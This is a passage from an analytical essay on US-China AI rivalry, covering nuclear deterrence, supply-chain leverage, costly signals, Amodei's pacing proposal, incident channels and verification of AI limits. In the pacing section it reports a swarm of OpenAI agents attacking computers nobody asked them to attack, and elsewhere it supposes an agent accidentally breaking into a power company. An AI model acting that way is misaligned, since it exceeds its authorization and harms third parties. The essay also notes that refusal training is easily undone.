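Faster growth might make up the difference. If the leader and follower start with equal output, and the leader's doubles every year while the follower's doubles every two, the leader's will be ten times as large after about six and a half years. If both spend the same share of their income, the leader could then match each new missile with an interceptor even at today's cost ratio of ten to one. But the follower could switch to weapons that interceptors don't stop. According to Winter-Levy, the United States and South Korea together have a thousand times North Korea's economic output and still can't force it to give up anything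 it really cares about.

Timing may matter more than cost. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory in the United States, warn in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that nuclear forces change very slowly. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade, and the first of a new class of American missile submarines will have taken 11 years to build. If AI made submarines possible to find within two years, a country that needed ten to replace them might be exposed for eight. Generous and colleagues suggest keeping many different means of retaliation ready and constantly inventing more, but recognise that this could start a destabilising arms race.

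The follower might not know that it was exposed. Millions of new sensors in the ocean would be hard to miss, but better software for analysing existing satellite data would leave no outward sign. In a partial precedent, the United States was unusually good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the 1960s to 1980s but did not attack, although it could never have found them all at once.

Fearon's argument is the stronger one for the next several years. Nets, decoys and extra warheads are available now, while the leader's sensor networks and interceptors would take years to build. Explosive growth would weaken his case, which relies on the follower having time to respond. The blog post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons would then only give a state without comparable AI more time. Rendall and colleagues note that leaders who feared a disarming strike might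 be quick to fire in a crisis, even if the fear was unfounded.

### Mutual dependence

Nuclear weapons do little to stop a rival from refusing to sell chips, because nobody would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over it. A threat to withhold something in return is easier to believe. China needs foreign chip designs and machines, while the United States needs rare earths, about 90 per cent of which China processes. *Chips & tokens at the fault lines* (Natalucci and Rebucci, 2026) and *Managing Sino-American interdependence* (Xu, 2026) both compare this mutual dependence to mutual assured destruction, with economic disruption in place of nuclear war.

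Their evidence is the escalation and truce of 2025. If the United States alone had held leverage, one would expect China to have given way or retaliated only for show. Instead, China matched each American step, and both governments suspended controls that autumn but did not revoke them. Natalucci and Rebucci liken this to keeping warheads on alert while agreeing not to launch them. The episode suggests that fear of retaliation mattered, but other things also encouraged restraint. Kelly and Hirson, in *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium on Trade*, expected President Trump to be wary of raising prices before the midterm elections, which are now over.

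This restraint lasts only as long as a country depends on its rival's supplies. Suppose a complete ban on chip sales to China would bring Washington 5 units of benefit, but losing Chinese rare earths would do it 8 units of harm, so Washington holds back. If new mines and refineries reduce that harm to 3, the ban becomes worthwhile, even though nothing has changed in China.

Each side is trying to end its dependence on the other first, because being vulnerable is frightening even when it keeps the peace. In late 2025 the US treasury secretary promised to end American dependence on Chinese rare earths within 18 to 24 months. Natalucci and Rebucci cite estimates that this will take at least five years, and that China will need five to ten years to make its own chip-design software or its own version of the most advanced machines for printing chips.

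An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, argues that China's leverage will fade sooner. A rare-earth ban hurts most at the start, but it also raises prices, which attracts government money and makes new mines profitable. If that is right, Beijing has a reason to use its leverage early. This is a small version of the commitment problem, because Washington cannot easily promise to leave China alone once the US has other suppliers. Chinese leaders may not see it that way, since Kelly and Hirson describe them as increasingly confident of breaking the American hold on advanced chips within several years.

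### What a standoff would look like

The United States and China would build separate supply chains for chips, AI models and robots. A port in Indonesia, for example, might want Chinese robots to move its containers and an American model to schedule its ships. Washington might refuse to license the chips if Chinese machines shared the network, and Beijing might refuse to license the robots' software if American engineers could inspect it. The port would then have to choose one country's system or pay for two that do not work together.

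Both governments already put pressure on third countries. In May 2025 Washington warned companies around the world that using Huawei's AI chips would break American export rules, and Beijing responded by tightening its rare-earth licences. Many recent American trade deals include "economic security" clauses aimed largely at China. But the two economies need not separate completely. China could keep buying American soybeans, for example, while each country hid its best AI models from the other. Natalucci and Rebucci expect several years of "unstable stability", in which the world is less integrated than before but not as divided as many people fear.

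Relations could look friendly for long periods. On 19 November 2026, Trump and Xi met for the third time that year, and Trump spoke of their "very special relationship" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The American rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies took effect the same day. Nvidia's chief executive had just resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. With less trade and fewer shared research projects, each government would rely more on spies to learn what the other was building, and a discovery could set off the next crisis.

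Both sides would spend heavily on warheads, submarines, decoys and interceptors. Some of the cheaper ways to protect a nuclear force also make accidents more likely. Missile trucks that drive faster crash more often, and a government that fears losing contact with its forces may let junior officers decide when to launch. Pimpale expects countries that doubt their deterrents to rely more on launching as soon as their sensors report an attack, which leaves little time to discover a false alarm.

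Even a small yearly risk of nuclear war adds up over a long standoff. If the risk were 1 per cent a year, the chance of war over 50 years would be about 40 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, it would be about 5 per cent. Nobody knows the true yearly risk, and it could fall if governments learn to manage crises better. Rendall and colleagues consider it a statistical near-certainty that nuclear deterrence will fail in the long run, but that is true only if the yearly risk does not keep shrinking.

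The two countries would also find it harder to work together against other dangers. Fearon expects AI to threaten security mainly by helping individuals and small groups make biological and other weapons of mass destruction. The United States and China both want to prevent that, but they would have to share information about the models they were hiding from each other.

### How it might end

A breakthrough could end the standoff by removing one side's protection. For example, China might learn to make the best chips, or the United States might learn to track every submarine. The side losing its protection would probably react before the new technology was fully in use. Kelly and Hirson think even a large Chinese advance in AI could lead Washington to tighten its controls and break the truce.

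One side might instead run out of money or political support, as the Soviet Union did. The follower seems more likely to, since a slower-growing economy has to spend a rising share of its income to keep up. But the leader could run out too. American AI companies increasingly borrow to build data centres, and Natalucci and Rebucci warn that competition from China could leave investors with disappointing returns. Exhaustion could also lead to war, because a government that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a strong motive to act before it does.

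An accident could turn the standoff into a war that neither side wanted. Several nuclear powers have promised to keep a human involved in any decision to launch. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* points out that they have not agreed on what this means or how to enforce it. A country could therefore claim to keep the promise while giving an officer only two minutes to approve a computer's recommendation.

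The best ending would be a settlement. Phenomenal World's *The Beijing Pivot* (2026) was optimistic, saying that the leaders' May summit marked the end of a decade of economic hostility. The leaders agreed there to create a joint board of trade, which first met in November, but they have not settled their disputes over chips. Kelly and Hirson judged an ambitious agreement the least likely of their three scenarios for 2026. Part of the difficulty, according to Pimpale, is that a leader has little reason to sign a treaty that only protects the follower, and past arms control worked when the burdens were similar on both sides. A settlement is therefore easier to reach once the follower has caught up. Limits on nuclear weapons would be especially hard to agree before then, because a country that fears better missile defences wants more warheads.

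### Whether delay helps peace

Miles Brundage, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, would welcome more time. He argues that fierce competition makes companies and countries neglect safety and security, and that the consequences get worse as AI improves. Kreps fears long uncertainty more than speed. Separate, secretive AI industries would make that uncertainty worse.

If AI develops more slowly in both countries, each has more time to protect its submarines and understand what the other is doing. But denying chips to one country slows only that country, while its rival's sensors and interceptors keep improving. The delayed country may eventually catch up, which would relieve its fear, but until then it has to keep its ability to retaliate.

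Meanwhile, the split between the two blocs would become harder to reverse. Chinese chipmakers and American robot makers that had grown behind trade barriers would lobby to keep them, and each year both countries would have less to lose from a complete break. This would gradually remove one reason for restraint, but also the fear of being cut off, which is one reason for war.

The Cold War suggests that losing trade is the smaller danger. The United States and the Soviet Union traded little and went through dangerous crises, but they never fought a direct war, most likely because they feared nuclear retaliation. Delay therefore probably makes a major war less likely as long as both sides' nuclear forces remain secure, though it may bring more embargoes and smaller confrontations. Beijing could tolerate being five years behind in AI if its submarines stayed hidden, but it would have much less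 reason to wait if it expected an American lead to expose them within that time.

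## Ways to lower the danger

A leading state can try to ease its rival's fear of being dominated or cut off from AI and robots. It can also slow the race, make an attack on its own AI industry less useful, or agree with its rival on rules and ways to check them. Each option requires the leader to give something up, and some make others harder to carry out.

### Promises of restraint

A country that is behind may attack the leader because it expects the leader to use a decisive advantage to destroy it. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not do this, even if it could. They argue that reassuring rivals would benefit the United States as well, since a preventive war would hurt it too. They note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the peace rather than to win a war.

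A promise proves little because a state can make one without giving anything up. Patell and Guest look for *costly signals*, actions whose cost either reveals a state's intentions or changes its incentives. They consider four kinds of cost and find a weakness in each.

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Why an aggressive leader might still accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Only if it breaks its promise, for example in lost reputation | A dominant state may not care about its reputation |
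| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | It gains even more from avoiding a war than a peaceful leader does |
| Instalment cost | Later or in stages, whatever it does | The same reason |
| Reducible cost | At once, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Domination may be worth more than the refund |

Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 4 to a peaceful government. An aggressive government gains the same 4, plus 6 from dominating its rival later. It would accept any sunk cost that the peaceful government would accept, so accepting one cannot show the rival which kind of government it faces.

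The two problems mentioned earlier affect all these signals. Patell and Guest call them the *power shift* problem (a much stronger leader may disregard the penalty) and the *type shift* problem (the leader's intentions may change).

One of their more speculative measures is an escrow, in which the United States would hand over valuable assets and lose them if it broke its promise. If it deposited $1 trillion, about 3 per cent of its annual output, and output then doubled every year, the deposit would be worth only about 0.1 per cent of output after five years, and a president could easily write it off. Shares in American AI companies would keep up with growth better. But whoever held the assets would have to be able to refuse to return them to the most powerful state in history.

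A *foreclosure guarantee* would make domination impossible rather than just harder. For example, American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications (the documents that set out how a model should behave) and train their models to refuse to help violate it. But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone who has the weights can undo the training cheaply. A model that refused to plan an attack might still help to invent a sensor that made one possible, or help to build a successor without the restriction. China would also have to be sure that the United States had no secret model.

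These measures are too weak to reassure a government that is certain it will be dominated, but they may be enough for one that is unsure. In the earlier example, the follower attacks only if it puts the chance of domination above 85 per cent, so lowering its estimate from 90 to 80 per cent would prevent the war, even though it would still think domination likely. For this reason, Patell and Guest suggest combining several measures. They also suggest talking regularly so that the rival can see whether American aims are changing.

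### Selling access and sharing the gains

Selling a rival some chips, or sharing what AI produces, directly addresses its fear of being cut off, whereas a promise not to destroy it would still leave it without chips. Selling or sharing also makes second place in the race more bearable.

The prisoner's dilemma described earlier gives an idea of how much sharing might be enough. The winner gets 10, racing costs each side 2, and a country that keeps to a normal pace against a faster rival has a one-in-four chance of winning. Speeding up alone then stops being worthwhile when:

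(0.5 − 0.25) × (10 − B) < 2

This holds if B, the loser's benefit, is above 2, so the loser needs to expect only a little over a fifth of what the winner gets. If the winner promises 4, and the loser would get 1 if the winner broke its word, each country only needs to believe that the promise has a little more than a one-in-three chance of being kept. The real numbers are unknown, but a promise does not have to be fully believable to change behaviour.

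The United States already sells chips to China under conditions. After the leaders met in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rhodium Group's transactional policy would also let Chinese companies rent chips remotely. Rhodium Group says that whichever policy Washington chose, it would first have to stop smuggling and unregulated renting. Otherwise, Chinese companies that disliked the conditions could get chips in those ways instead.

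Sharing access may also help the rival build weapons, because a data centre that searches for new medicines can also simulate weapons. Renting reduces this risk because the owner can cut off a customer, but customers fear being cut off. A contract could require a year's notice before a cut-off, or let the customer keep a reserve of chips at home. Either term would make the supply more dependable, but would also make it harder to stop a customer that was designing weapons.

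Beijing may not want the chips on these terms. Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200. American supporters of sales have said openly that they want to keep China dependent, which gives Beijing reason to treat the offer as a trap.

Sharing results could avoid that difficulty. If American AI found a cure for a disease and Chinese factories learned to make it, nobody could take the knowledge back. Patell and Guest suggest that diplomats emphasise such uses of AI, which would also benefit rivals. But a healthier population would not protect China from an American army with better AI, so sharing results can only supplement other measures.

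Washington also has a programme to promote exports of American AI to friendly countries. Winter-Levy and Tawil argued in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (June 2026) that the government should use it as a tool of foreign policy, not to approve deals that companies would have made anyway. The day after the paper was published, Washington cut off foreign users of Anthropic's best models, so a guaranteed supply would be the most useful thing the programme could offer.

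### Slowing down while keeping the lead

Restraint and sharing don't slow the race. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026). One of his reasons was that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks delaying critically powerful models by a year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent the extra time on safety research.

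Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law prevents such agreements. Finally, democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would include a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

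The speed limit is a waiting period before a company may use a new model to improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), which draws on a Reuters report. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and is delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

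The idea has support beyond one company. In August, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter about being able to slow frontier AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, also responded favourably to Amodei's essay (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*).

Amodei argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes his warning that if they slow by more, Chinese projects will pull ahead and could come to dominate democracies militarily. He therefore wants the United States not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking machines, and to crack down on smuggling, remote access and unauthorised distillation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing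 the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three bills that Amodei backs for this purpose: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

Suppose American developers are three months ahead of Chinese developers and work at half speed for a year, making six months' worth of progress. Pacing while staying ahead would then require slowing China if its developers would otherwise make nine or more months' worth of progress that year.

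| China's pace during that year | American lead at the end |
|---|---|
| Full speed | Three months behind |
| Three-quarters speed | None |
| Half speed | Three months ahead |

China might slow down even without tighter controls. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that American limits would also slow China, because Chinese developers that learn from American models through distillation would have less capable models to copy. The essay *America First* assumes that no other country can produce a frontier model and asks whether the United States could then slow down alone.

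Supporters of strict chip controls face a difficulty. If Chinese developers mostly copy American work, the United States can slow down without losing its lead and has less need to deny them chips. If they can advance on their own, slowing down is riskier and the case for controls is stronger, but China is also better able to race.

The main objection to Amodei's plan is that denying rivals access intensifies the race that pacing is supposed to make safer. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry called his essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepts that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. The ministry treated one executive's personal essay as if it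 were government policy, another sign that a rival can easily confuse a company with its state.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. By the logic of the prisoner's dilemma, China would probably hurry if it expected to get nothing from second place. Chinese developers might then become less careful even as American developers became more careful.

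Critics also question Amodei's motives. Karpf objects that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and should not decide how fast others may develop AI. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University points out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Both are good reasons for governments to set the limits, but neither shows that the limits are a bad idea.

Amodei can reply that unrestrained racing would be worse for everybody, and that he only needs the controls to gain a year or two. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. A delay is enough for Amodei's immediate purpose, but China would then catch up a little later, with its own chip industry and a grievance. The delay would therefore be worthwhile only if the two governments also used it to reach an agreement.

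In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want Washington to threaten to throttle trade unless China agrees to a deal that binds both sides. This would at least let China avoid or end denial by agreeing to limits. The threat could still frighten Beijing, which has answered earlier threats by restricting rare earths and building its own supply. Beijing would also have to believe that Washington would stop throttling trade once they had a deal.

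### Making an attack less useful

An attack is also less tempting if it would achieve little. For example, if the target keeps copies of its models and spare computing power elsewhere, an attack would set it back two weeks instead of two years.

Frelinger and Mueller at RAND propose an "AGI Rideout" strategy that combines a more resilient AI industry with new defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. They want the United States to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and to keep its options open afterwards. The strategy does not aim to win the race or to slow it. Its practical advantage is that one country can begin it without anyone else's consent.

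In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND colleague Michael Mazarr proposes that the United States and China also reassure each other by formally promising not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, learn as much as it could about the other's progress, and prepare its society for attacks and accidents involving AI. Mazarr admits that there is too little trust for promises alone to be enough, so his plan centres on resilience.

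He presents this as an alternative to deterrence by sabotage. He argues that nuclear peace rested on each superpower's ability to survive a first strike and retaliate, not on a constant threat to strike first. His plan also depends on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so that neither side ever faces a moment when it is about to lose everything. If he is right, a state that falls behind in one field can respond before it falls behind in all of them.

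If progress is sudden, resilience to sabotage could increase the danger, because a rival about to lose its chance of sabotage might attack before the protection is complete.

Two parts of Mazarr's plan also conflict. It calls for hiding and dispersing AI systems, and for knowing as much as possible about the other side's. If both countries hide their data centres well, each will know less about the other's. Protection that doesn't depend on secrecy, such as spare power supplies, stronger buildings and better defences against hackers, makes this problem less severe and should come first.

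### What Trump and Xi agreed

The US and Chinese governments have begun to deal with the danger of mistakes. After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, both said they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The summit produced no major breakthrough, but analysts thought its working groups could help stop disputes from growing.

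A channel would help if an AI agent broke into a Chinese power company by accident. In the earlier example, Chinese officials who saw signs of an attack during a crisis should put the chance of a real one at about 83 per cent. Suppose Washington would call to say it was an accident after 90 per cent of real accidents, but would also falsely say so after 30 per cent of real attacks. Such a call should lower the Chinese estimate only to about 63 per cent.

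If the Americans also sent the agent's records, and a real attacker could fake such records convincingly only 5 per cent of the time, the estimate would fall to about 22 per cent. The channel therefore needs engineers and agreed kinds of evidence as well as a telephone line.

The November understanding concerns weapons. Bessent told the television channel CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's report mentions other safeguards but does not describe them. Both governments announced the September steps, but the report of the November understanding rests on one American official's spoken account. Neither news report mentions a signed text.

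Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions", then of "major military actions". A small drone strike might count under the first phrase but not the second. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding seems to cover more weapons, but it is vaguer, which makes it easier to break without anyone noticing.

Neither report describes an agreement on the technologies the two countries deny each other. In November 2026 both governments announced new controls, which covered rented chips and legged robots. The tariff cuts their Board of Trade is discussing cover only non-strategic imports, such as farm products and consumer goods, worth about $30 billion from each side. Bessent said competition would not affect the promise on military AI. Keeping that promise separate from competition may protect it from a trade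 dispute, but it does not reduce the fear of being cut off.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, when they may settle the tariff cuts and the future of the truce. They could also promise to give each other notice before tightening controls on chips, robots or rare earths. Neither side would have to sell anything, and each could see at once whether the other had kept its promise.

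### How a limit could be verified

Most limits on AI would be much harder to check. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) compare these limits with a treaty that banned one Soviet missile but allowed another that looked the same on the outside. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. No instrument can check an AI model this way, and research into the inner workings of models has not produced evidence that all experts would accept.

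Models also change faster than diplomats negotiate, and Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for arms control. They favour confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without setting limits. The incident channel is one such measure.

Computing power is easier to check than software, since inspectors could count chips or compare a site's electricity use with its declared work. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) discusses methods that a country can use alone and methods that need the other's cooperation. A country can watch buildings and recruit spies on its own, but it needs the other's permission to send inspectors inside.

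Somebody has to see the work to know what the chips are doing. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with some embedded evaluators. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, also argue that limits on developing and deploying frontier AI can be verified and independently audited. But an evaluator whom Washington trusts may not satisfy Beijing, and neither government would want the other's experts to learn how its best models work. Inspectors from a neutral country might help, if both sides trusted them to keep secrets.

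Even perfect inspection of known laboratories would not reveal a secret one. Patell and Guest think ruling out a secret laboratory could require tracking large amounts of compute across a whole country. Smuggling makes this harder because nobody has a reliable record of where the chips went. Legal sales of registered chips would leave a better record, so strict denial may make a later agreement harder to verify if chips are smuggled anyway.

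The speed of AI research also affects how good the inspectors must be. If they have a 20 per cent chance of finding a secret project each month, a project that takes a year has a 7 per cent chance of escaping them (0.8^12). If AI shortens the same project to three months, its chance of escaping rises to 51 per cent. To reduce that to 7 per cent, the inspectors would need a nearly 60 per cent chance of finding it each month. An agreement to limit the speed of research would therefore make other limits easier to verify, but the two governments would have to negotiate it before research became that fast.
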